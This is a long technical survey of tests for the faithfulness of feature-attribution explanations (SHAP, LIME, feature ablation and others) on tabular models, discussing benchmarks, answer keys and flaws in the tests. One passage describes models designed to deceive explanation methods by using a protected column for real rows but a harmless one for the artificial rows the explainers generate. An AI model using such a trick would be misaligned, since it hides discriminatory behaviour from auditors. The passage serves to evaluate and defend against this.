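Hameed and colleagues add three safeguards to the plot of each ablation curve.

The floor is the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. Deleting columns removes information, and a model left with no information should perform at about the floor. If the curve drops below it, the replacement values have probably pushed the rows outside the data distribution.

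When each row has its own ranking, accuracy can also fall because the test removes the evidence for each row's correct prediction. Suppose a model adds up evidence, and an applicant's income contributes +3 towards "will repay" while the debts contribute −1. The total is +2, so the model correctly predicts repayment. Replacing the income with an average value that contributes 0 leaves −1, so the prediction flips. If every row works like this, accuracy falls to zero even though every altered row is ordinary. A global ranking can't select the supporting evidence separately for each row.

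The cut-off comes from four columns of random numbers, which Hameed and colleagues add to the table before training. These columns have nothing to do with the labels, so any column that ranks below them is probably unimportant, and the tester should ignore the curve from there on. When each row has its own ranking, the cut-off is the best average rank among the random columns:

$$\text{cut-off} = \min_{j \in R} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i^j$$

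Here $R$ is the set of random columns, $N$ the number of rows and $o_i^j$ the rank of column $j$ in row $i$. Summing the one-hot attributions moved the cut-off to the right, so more of the curve was usable. The safeguard assumes that the model ignores the random columns. But a model that has overfitted a small table may use them, and a faithful attribution would then rank them highly.

The random-order curve serves the same purpose as in the image tests, and the area between it and the ablation curve measures how much better a ranking is than a random one.

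### What the 1,350 experiments found

Hameed and colleagues ran the test on four public datasets and a synthetic one, using small neural networks and three explanation methods. They report 1,350 experiments, which would require five baselines, but they list only four, which would give 1,080.

They measured the damage from unrealistic rows as the area between the floor and any part of the curve below it, up to the cut-off. With a separate ranking for each row, the average area was 0.024 when the replacement came from the furthest row, 0.007 for the median and 0.008 for random draws from the column. On the synthetic table, performance under the extreme replacement fell below the floor within the first 15% of columns. Without the floor, a tester might have mistaken that steep drop for evidence of an excellent explanation.

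All three areas were about half as large with a global ranking. This fits the point about income and debts, since removing each row's supporting evidence could account for some of the area below the floor.

The next table ranks the baselines by the average area between their curves and the random-order curve, where larger is better.

| Baseline | Separate ranking for each row | One global ranking |
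|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Column median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Training rows | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for explanations of single rows but hardly at all for global rankings, except when the baseline is the nearest neighbours. But the order of the baselines in the test doesn't necessarily show which one gives the most faithful explanations. An attribution relative to the opposite class shows which columns separate a row from that class, and replacing those columns is a good way to change the prediction. If the baseline is near neighbours instead, the attribution shows what distinguishes the row from similar cases, most of which probably have the same predicted class, so it can be correct and still do badly in a test that counts wrong classifications.

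### Shuffled labels and scrambled trees

The shuffled-label floor uses only part of the randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of a model trained on the true labels with explanations of one trained on shuffled labels, but Hameed and colleagues measured only the performance of the model trained on shuffled labels. The floor can therefore reveal a bad replacement value, but not an explanation method that would give the same explanation whatever the model had learned.

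The full label test would also work on tables. A tester could train boosted trees on shuffled labels until the trees had memorised the labels, then check whether the SHAP values for the same rows change. Haug and colleagues suggest randomisation tests as a useful addition to ablation.

The weight test transfers less easily to tree ensembles because they have no top layer that everything passes through. Scrambling from the top down, as in *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023), depends on each layer processing the output of the one below, but the trees in a random forest run independently. Boosted trees are trained in order, but the finished model just adds up their outputs, so scrambling the last tree changes only one term of the sum.

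A tester can still scramble parts of a tree, but has to decide which parts. For example, the loan tree predicts a risk of 0.8 if the debt-to-income ratio exceeds 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. If the tester swaps the two outputs, the tree still uses only the ratio, so a faithful attribution should still rank it first, but with the opposite sign. If the tester makes the tree split on income instead, the ranking should change. Binder and colleagues made a similar point about partly scrambled networks.

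Pereira and colleagues left randomisation tests out of their 2026 benchmark because they consider these tests more useful for deep learning. The layer-by-layer test can still be used on neural networks trained on tabular data.

### A benchmark on 32 tables

In that benchmark, published in May 2026, Pereira and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each of 32 tables. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one column at a time with its mean and uses the change in the model's output as that column's attribution. They explained up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and five that all three got wrong.

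Two of their measures concern faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the attributions and the effects of replacing single columns. Selectivity is the deletion-style test they adapted from images. The table shows results for models with F1 scores between 70 and 75%, on rows that all three models got right.

| Method | Faithfulness estimate, mean (high is good) | Faithfulness estimate, best model | Selectivity, mean (low is good) |
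|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.956 | 0.495 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.980 | 0.500 |
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Feature ablation scores far higher than the other methods on the faithfulness estimate, with a mean between 0.81 and 0.94 in all ten performance bands for these rows. The methods are practically tied on Selectivity. In this band, the best and worst methods differ by 0.012, while a single method's values vary by more than 0.2 across models. The gap between the best and worst methods was at most 0.041 in every band.

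The small differences may not be pure noise, since feature ablation had the best mean Selectivity in nine of the ten bands. But the benchmark doesn't include a random ranking for comparison, so the near-tie could mean that all three rankings are good or that a random ranking would score about the same.

Pereira and colleagues also expected better classifiers to have better explanations, but found little evidence that they do. They think the complexity of the data matters more, but the correlation between the number of columns and the faithfulness estimate was only weak to moderate.

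### When the method and the test share a rule

Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's high scores to its similarity to the faithfulness estimate. Feature ablation scores a column by the effect of replacing its value, and the faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with that same effect. If both use the same replacement value, the correlation is 1 whenever it is defined. The average of 0.905 suggests that the method and the test didn't always use the same values.

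A bad explanation can get a perfect score of this kind. Suppose the loan tree also adds 0.05 to the risk if the applicant earns less than 4,000. An applicant with an income of 3,000 and a ratio of 0.5 has a risk of 0.85, mostly because of the ratio. The mean income is 5,000 and the mean ratio is 0.42, which is still above the threshold. Feature ablation therefore attributes 0.05 to income and 0 to both the ratio and the debt payments, and the faithfulness estimate is 1. An attribution of 0.6 to the ratio, 0.05 to income and 0 to the payments describes the tree much better, but its faithfulness estimate is −0.43. The test can't detect the error in feature ablation because both replace features with their means.

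Selectivity is less circular because it removes columns cumulatively, but its first step has the same problem. If the test and feature ablation use the same replacement values, the column that feature ablation ranks first is always the one whose removal lowers the output most.

Some other tests also overlap with the methods they assess. One checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the row and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy this condition, such as integrated gradients, pass trivially. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* analyses a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in a notice of refusal, which picks the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. The paper proves that this is the same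 as maximising a version of the faithfulness correlation that draws sets of factors with Shapley weights. A lender that chose its reasons this way and checked them with this version would therefore always find its own procedure best.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show how general the problem is. Many tests create artificial rows $n$ in a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of the row $x$ and measure how badly the attributions $I$ predict the model's outputs $m(n)$. For any such test, one can define a method that is certain to win it:

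$$I'(x) = \arg\min_I \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\big(m(n),\; m(x) + I \cdot (n - x)\big)$$

$F$ is the test's measure of error. With squared error and a Gaussian-noise neighbourhood, a version of LIME scores best. With other neighbourhoods, the gradient or SHAP scores best, much as Yeh and colleagues had proved for infidelity.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that a simple explanation that fits a complicated model well in one neighbourhood always fits it badly in some other neighbourhood. For the original loan tree, for example, an attribution of zero to the ratio is exactly right for small changes around 0.5, but wrong by 0.6 for changes that take the ratio below 0.4.

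An attribution method and its faithfulness test can reasonably use the same replacement rule in some cases. If a lender wants to know what the model would predict if an applicant's income were changed to the mean, feature ablation computes this directly. The faithfulness estimate then only checks that the software works, and a high score is no evidence that feature ablation is better than SHAP for any other purpose.

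### Small noise in place of a replacement value

OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanations of tabular models, avoids replacement values. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, add a little Gaussian noise to columns and record how much the predicted probability moves. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top $k$ columns, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to all the others:

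$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{top } k})|\,\big], \qquad \text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{rest}})|\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the row with noise in the columns named by the subscript. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues report the area under the curve over all values of $k$ to avoid having to pick one. Small noise keeps the altered rows close to a real one, and the absolute value prevents increases and decreases from cancelling when the tester averages over noisy copies.

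The table shows their results for logistic regressions on records of home equity credit and on census incomes.

| Explanation | Credit, PGI | Credit, PGU | Census, PGI | Census, PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.124 |

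SHAP's PGI is barely better than random here, but in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, independent Shapley values gave the best possible ranking for the same type of model. That experiment set columns to their mean, while PGI makes small changes around the current value. If an applicant's income is exactly average, SHAP assigns it no importance, but a little noise in the income still changes the prediction. The two tests measure different things, so the low PGI doesn't show that SHAP is unfaithful.

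Agarwal and colleagues treat the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. On the census data, the plain gradient ranked the features almost exactly as the coefficients did, while LIME's rank correlation with the coefficients was 0.876. Yet LIME had a slightly better PGI. The difference is tiny, but the less accurate ranking should not have the better score.

Small noise also works poorly for trees. For the loan applicant with a ratio of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would practically never cross the threshold at 0.4, so PGI would be almost zero whichever column was ranked first. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would cross it about 16% of the time and PGI would be about 0.095. Rawal and colleagues found the same pattern with a simple threshold model, where PGI didn't distinguish the right column from the wrong one until the noise was wide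 enough to create unrealistic rows. Noise also turns a one-hot 0 or 1 into a meaningless fraction unless the tester treats categories separately.

Rawal and colleagues then tested the two measures on models designed to deceive. These models use a protected column, such as race or sex, to classify real rows, but a harmless column to classify the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP generates. An accurate explanation identifies the protected column, and a good test should favor it. PGI failed in three of ten cases and PGU in seven, because both also rely on artificial rows.

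Their own test, AXE, made no such errors. It takes the columns an explanation ranks highest, finds the real rows most similar to the explained row in those columns, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the explained row. AXE never runs the model on an artificial row. Like conditional replacement, though, it can credit a column that the model ignores if that column is correlated with one the model uses.

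### Taking the direction of the change into account

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, try to repair the deletion test for methods that describe the effect of small changes to a column, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. An ordinary deletion test favours methods that compare the row with a baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Iselborn and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a method gets the best possible score if, for any set of columns, its attributions add up exactly to the effect of replacing them. Integrated gradients does this for a linear model. The plain gradient of a linear model gives the exact effect of small changes, but it scored only slightly better than random attributions.

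The trouble lies in the direction of the replacement, as it did for the plain gradient in the house-price test. Suppose the gradient for income is positive, and the replacement raises an applicant's income from 3,000 to 5,000. The score then rises by, say, 0.1, and the test treats this as an error, although the gradient correctly predicts an increase. Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects the sign of each step:

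$$\text{DPC}_t = \text{sign}(a_i)\cdot\text{sign}(\delta_i)\cdot\big[s(x^{(t)}) - s(x^{(t-1)})\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of the column replaced at step $t$, $s$ is the class score, and $\delta_i$ is positive if the replacement lowers the column's value and negative if it raises it. In the example, $a_i$ is positive and $\delta_i$ is negative, so the 0.1 increase in the score counts as a drop of 0.1, as it should for a correct attribution.

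Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 explanation settings on skin photographs and on a credit table with 8,290 rows and 20 columns, using a linear model and a neural network for each. Under DPC, the gradient did best for the linear model on the credit table, and DeepLIFT SHAP often did worse than random attributions. This reverses the ordinary test's result, so they recommend using the two tests together. Both scores come from the same altered rows, so adding DPC requires no extra model runs.

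DPC is also fast and repeatable. Infidelity, which can test the same kind of explanation, uses random changes to the input and needed about 640 model evaluations per photograph for a stable result, while DPC needed 40 and was typically almost ten times faster.

The evidence that DPC and infidelity measure the same thing is mixed. Better explanations should have higher DPC and lower infidelity, so the correlation between them should be negative. With LIME left out, it was −0.71 for the linear model on the credit table and −0.42 for the neural network. Among the 729 LIME settings, it was −0.83 for the linear model but +0.70 for the neural network. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to infidelity, whose values for the network were nearly identical. They also point out that the worst infidelity scores were for settings where LIME had failed and returned almost no attributions.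 This is plausible, but no correct explanation of the network was available to check it against.

DPC still replaces values with the column mean, so it can create unrealistic rows. Iselborn and colleagues also found it less accurate on images, where each step replaces many pixels at once. The correction needs a direction of change, but a change from clerk to nurse is neither an increase nor a decrease, and a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. DPC is therefore of little use for categorical features and tree ensembles, which are both common in tabular work.

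## Tests based on value ranges, calibrated on transparent models

LIME's version for tables attaches a range of values to each column it ranks. For the loan applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5, it might report that a ratio between 0.4 and 0.6 raised the predicted risk. A tester can use this range to choose the replacement value, so no value has to stand for "absent". If the range is right, the predicted risk should barely change when the ratio moves within it but change a good deal when the ratio moves outside.

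Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues first tried this on records of business processes in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020). They used XGBoost, a popular boosted ensemble method, to predict outcomes such as whether a hospital patient with sepsis would return to the emergency room. They ruled out deleting values because XGBoost handles missing values itself.

For each case, they generated ten explanations, since LIME's top ten columns often changed between runs (SHAP's never did). They picked the columns that ranked highly most often and replaced their values with random ones from outside the range. SHAP gives only a number for each column, so they built its ranges from values of the column that had similar SHAP values in other cases. The probability of the predicted class changed by between a quarter and a little over half on average, usually slightly more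 for SHAP. They judged this low to moderate.

### Inside the range and just outside it

In 2021, Velmurugan and colleagues split the test in two. Explanation-supporting fidelity, $S$, uses altered rows whose new values lie inside the ranges, and explanation-contrary fidelity, $C$, uses rows whose new values lie just outside them:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{|X_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x' \in X_{\text{in}}} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{f(x)}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x' \in X_{\text{out}}} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{f(x)}$$

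Here $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ are the two sets of altered rows. For a classifier, $f$ is the probability of the class it originally predicted, and for a regression model it is the prediction itself. High values of both are good.

For the loan tree, the correct range is all values above its threshold of 0.4. Changing the value within this range doesn't change the risk, so $S$ is 1. Changing it to 0.39 lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.2, a relative change of 0.75, so $C$ is 0.75. A perfect explanation can therefore score below 1 on $C$.

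An explanation with the right column but a range of 0.45 to 0.55 gets $S = 1$ and $C = 0$, because the tree's output is the same just outside that range as inside it. An explanation that contains only income, which the tree ignores, gets the same scores. High supporting fidelity therefore means little unless contrary fidelity is also high.

### Using a decision tree to choose the settings

The test requires choosing how many columns to alter and how wide to make SHAP's ranges. Velmurugan and colleagues chose both settings with a decision tree, where the right answer is visible, and then applied the test to XGBoost. They used six public tables, three for classification (diabetes, breast cancer and census incomes) and three for regression (Boston house prices, bike rentals and student results).

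The first phase uses no perturbation. The true features for each row are the columns on the path the tree follows to predict that row. Velmurugan and colleagues measured recall, as Ribeiro and colleagues had done for LIME, and added precision, the share of the explanation's top columns that are on the path.

| Table (columns) | Recall, LIME | Recall, SHAP | Precision, LIME | Precision, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
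| Diabetes (8) | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.855 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Census incomes (104) | 0.756 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.850 |
| House prices (13) | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.932 |
| Bike rentals (12) | 0.803 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Student results (58) | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.995 |

LIME's recall is clearly worse than SHAP's only on the two tables with the most columns. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to LIME's instability, since it samples a limited number of altered rows regardless of how many columns the table has.

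Some of the recall values are not far above chance. The explanation may name as many columns as the tree's longest path has splits, or two-thirds of all columns if that path has more splits than there are columns. A random choice of columns would therefore have an average recall of about 0.67 on the bike rentals, compared with the 0.80 and 0.82 in the table. On the census data, it would have an average recall of only about 0.16, so SHAP's 0.99 there is much stronger evidence.

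In the second phase, they used the trees to choose the settings. They sorted each explanation's columns into ten bands by the size of the attribution and looked for the number of bands that best matched the tree's path. For regression, the best choice was the top nine bands. For classification, they chose seven for LIME and eight for SHAP.

SHAP's ranges depend on a width, set as a percentage of the column's SHAP value. If a column has a SHAP value of 0.2 and the width is 50%, the tester collects every value of that column whose SHAP value lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest and largest of these column values become the ends of the range. The best width brings these ends closest to the thresholds on the tree's path.

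The best widths were 10, 50 and 100% for the three classification tables and 10, 10 and 70% for the regression tables. Velmurugan and colleagues averaged them and used 50% for classification and 30% for regression, although 30% was not the best width for any of the regression tables. Because the best width varied so much between single trees, these averages are an unreliable basis for choosing the width for an ensemble of 100 trees.

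### LIME and SHAP on the classifiers

They then ran the test on the trees themselves and, in the third phase, on XGBoost.

| Classifier | Supporting, LIME | Supporting, SHAP | Contrary, LIME | Contrary, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, tree | 0.9306 | 0.9824 | 0.4648 | 0.4480 |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 0.8105 | 0.8984 | 0.5023 | 0.1169 |
| Breast cancer, tree | 0.9289 | 1.0000 | 0.3780 | 0.6701 |
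| Breast cancer, XGBoost | 0.9810 | 0.9968 | 0.1125 | 0.0076 |
| Census incomes, tree | 0.9036 | 0.8032 | 0.1592 | 0.4103 |
| Census incomes, XGBoost | 0.6730 | 0.9816 | 0.3702 | 0.1176 |

On the diabetes data with XGBoost, values just outside LIME's ranges changed the predicted probability by 50% on average, compared with 12% for SHAP's ranges. The ends of the ranges are meaningful only if values inside them change the prediction less. The change inside the ranges, which is one minus the supporting fidelity, was 19% for LIME and 10% for SHAP, so moving outside the range made a clear difference for LIME but almost none for SHAP.

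The same comparison favours SHAP on the census data. The change was 33% inside LIME's ranges and 37% outside them, but 2% inside SHAP's ranges and 12% outside them. Contrary fidelity alone would have favoured LIME there too.

These results are weak evidence about SHAP because SHAP doesn't provide ranges. The testers constructed them with the 50% rule, so a low score may be due to the rule rather than to SHAP. "Just outside" may also be a longer step for one method than for the other. The experiment didn't include a control with arbitrary ranges around each value, which would have shown how far the predictions move without any information from an explanation. Velmurugan and colleagues warn users not to assume that stepping outside a range will change the prediction, and they don't say which method is better.

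### Every regression model got the same score

LIME and SHAP both scored 1.000 for supporting fidelity and 0.000 for contrary fidelity on all three regression trees and all three XGBoost regression models. An explanation that listed only unused columns would get the same scores, so for regression the test could not distinguish LIME from SHAP, or either from a useless method.

Velmurugan and colleagues think the changes were too small. The new values probably never moved a row to another leaf (the end of a branch). This is plausible for the XGBoost model of house prices, whose 100 trees have one split each.

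It is harder to accept for the single tree that predicts house prices. That tree has 344 leaves for 354 training houses, and the test altered every column above the lowest band at once. A tree with more leaves should be more likely to put an altered row in a different leaf, yet the diabetes tree has only nine, and its predictions changed by over 40% just outside the ranges. SHAP's ranges were narrower for regression, which would make the steps smaller, but LIME's ranges don't depend on that setting.

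A programming error, such as comparing a prediction with itself, would produce the same scores. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether that happened, but the code is public, so one could find out by counting how often an altered row reaches a new leaf.

The supporting fidelity of 1.000 doesn't show that the ranges are correct for these models, though Velmurugan and colleagues also suggest it does. If no change moved the predictions, any range would have scored 1.000. One remedy is to read the thresholds from the trees, which is possible even for XGBoost, and choose a replacement value just past the nearest threshold.

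### The 2023 follow-up

A 2023 follow-up dropped the perturbations and expanded the first phase. It compared explanations directly with 35 transparent models on 14 tables. The models were decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each column as if the columns were independent within each class.

It also added two explanation methods. LINDA-BN fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, to altered copies of the row. ACV looks for the smallest set of columns that is enough to keep the prediction the same. The table shows the precision of all four methods on the census data.

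| Model | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN | ACV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

LIME is perfect on one model and nearly useless on another with the same data. The follow-up concludes that no method is best overall, and that choosing one requires knowing what type of model it will explain. LINDA-BN and ACV did poorly, but neither was meant to produce attributions, so the testers had to derive them.

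SHAP's low score on logistic regression has a similar cause. The answer key ranks columns by the size of their coefficients, which are the same for every row. SHAP's values also depend on how far the row is from the column means. SHAP therefore correctly gives no credit to an income that is exactly average, but this counts as a mistake under the answer key. The follow-up acknowledges that the two definitions differ.

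Recall also depends on the cut-off. For a decision tree on the census data, recall was 0.76 for LIME and 0.99 for SHAP in the 2021 test, but 0.15 and 0.19 in the 2023 test. The 2023 test counted only columns whose weights were in the top 5% of the range. Often only one or two columns qualify, while the tree's path may involve many more.

### What counts as the right answer

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, use an answer key that differs from row to row. The log odds of a logistic regression are a sum with one term per column:

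$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + \sum_{m} w_m x_m$$

They take $w_m x_m$ as the true importance of column $m$ for that row, and use a similar sum for naive Bayes. Over 20 tables, the average rank correlation with the logistic regression's terms was 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP. A simple method that shuffles one column and averages the change in the log odds did better than both, at 0.55.

The order depended on how the data was scaled. Rescaling each numerical column by its smallest and largest values, instead of its mean and standard deviation, lowered LIME's score to 0.15 and left SHAP's at 0.397. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

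Part of the reason may be that the answer key itself depends on where each column has its zero. For any constant $c$,

$$w_0 + w_m x_m = (w_0 + w_m c) + w_m (x_m - c)$$

so a model can make identical predictions with a different term for the column. An average income contributes nothing if the mean is coded as 0, but something if the lowest income is. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues call their terms the only decomposition the model uses. That is true for a given coding of the columns, but the coding is the modeller's choice.

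Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, convert the explanations to the answer key's definition before comparing the two. For SHAP, they add back the average of each term. If a term involves two columns, they compare it with the sum of the explanation's values for both. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explanations and the answer key, where 0 is perfect, for additive models whose terms each use only some of the columns.

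| Table and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices, neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Credit applications, smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Credit applications, neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores result partly from the test's design, as in the linear experiments by Janzing and colleagues. When each term uses one column, adding the term's average to the Shapley value gives the term's value, which the test counts as the correct answer. The scores mainly confirm that the software estimates Shapley values well. A harder test used 2,000 randomly generated formulas, many of them with interactions. SHAP still did best, but every method's errors grew as the formulas involved more columns and larger interactions.

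### From simple models to complex ones

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue, as do Carmichael and Scheirer, that a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to succeed on a complex one. This is reasonable if the failure is real. SHAP's 0.32 on the logistic regression mostly reflects a different definition of importance, so it is weak evidence that SHAP would fail on neural networks. LIME's errors on the smooth curves are more worrying because they remained after the definitions were aligned.

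The 2021 results cover the same test on a tree and on XGBoost for each table, and the conclusions from the trees did not carry over to XGBoost. SHAP had higher contrary fidelity than LIME on two of the three classification trees and nearly the same on the third, but LIME scored higher on all three XGBoost classifiers. On the breast cancer table, SHAP's contrary fidelity fell from 0.67 with the tree to below 0.01 with XGBoost.

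It is unclear how much of this comes from the explanations and how much from the settings. Velmurugan and colleagues noticed that as the models became more complex, LIME's attributions seemed to spread over more bands and SHAP's over fewer. The "top eight bands" may therefore contain a different share of the columns in XGBoost than in the tree used to choose the number eight. Repeating the calibration on trees of increasing depth would show whether the best settings level off or keep changing.

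The ranking of explanation methods can also reverse when the task changes but the type of model stays the same. *AGOP-IxG* trained networks of one design on three synthetic tables with 20 columns and compared the explanations with the rules that had generated the labels. On a linear rule, LIME had a higher rank correlation with the right answer than SHAP (0.696 against 0.642). SHAP did better on a nonlinear rule (0.511 against 0.358) and on a rule with interactions (0.466 against 0.230), so testing only the linear rule would have led to the wrong choice for the other two.

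This answer key describes the data, though, and a trained network may not have learned the rule. On the two harder tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of new ones, so they had partly memorised random errors in the labels. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, avoids the mismatch by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted networks that follow the rule exactly. The answer key is then reliable, but handcrafted networks may not behave like ones that learned from data.

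*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) derives the true importance of each column from the trained network. The table has three columns, with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A column's true importance is the change in the network's output when that column's value drops by one step. This small change keeps the row inside the space the training data came from.

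This is a perturbation test with a very small step, so it would have the same problem with the loan tree as the small noise in OpenXAI. Covering the space with training data also works only for tables with very few columns. Three columns with 101 possible values each allow about a million different rows, while eight columns, as in the diabetes data, would allow about 10 quadrillion.
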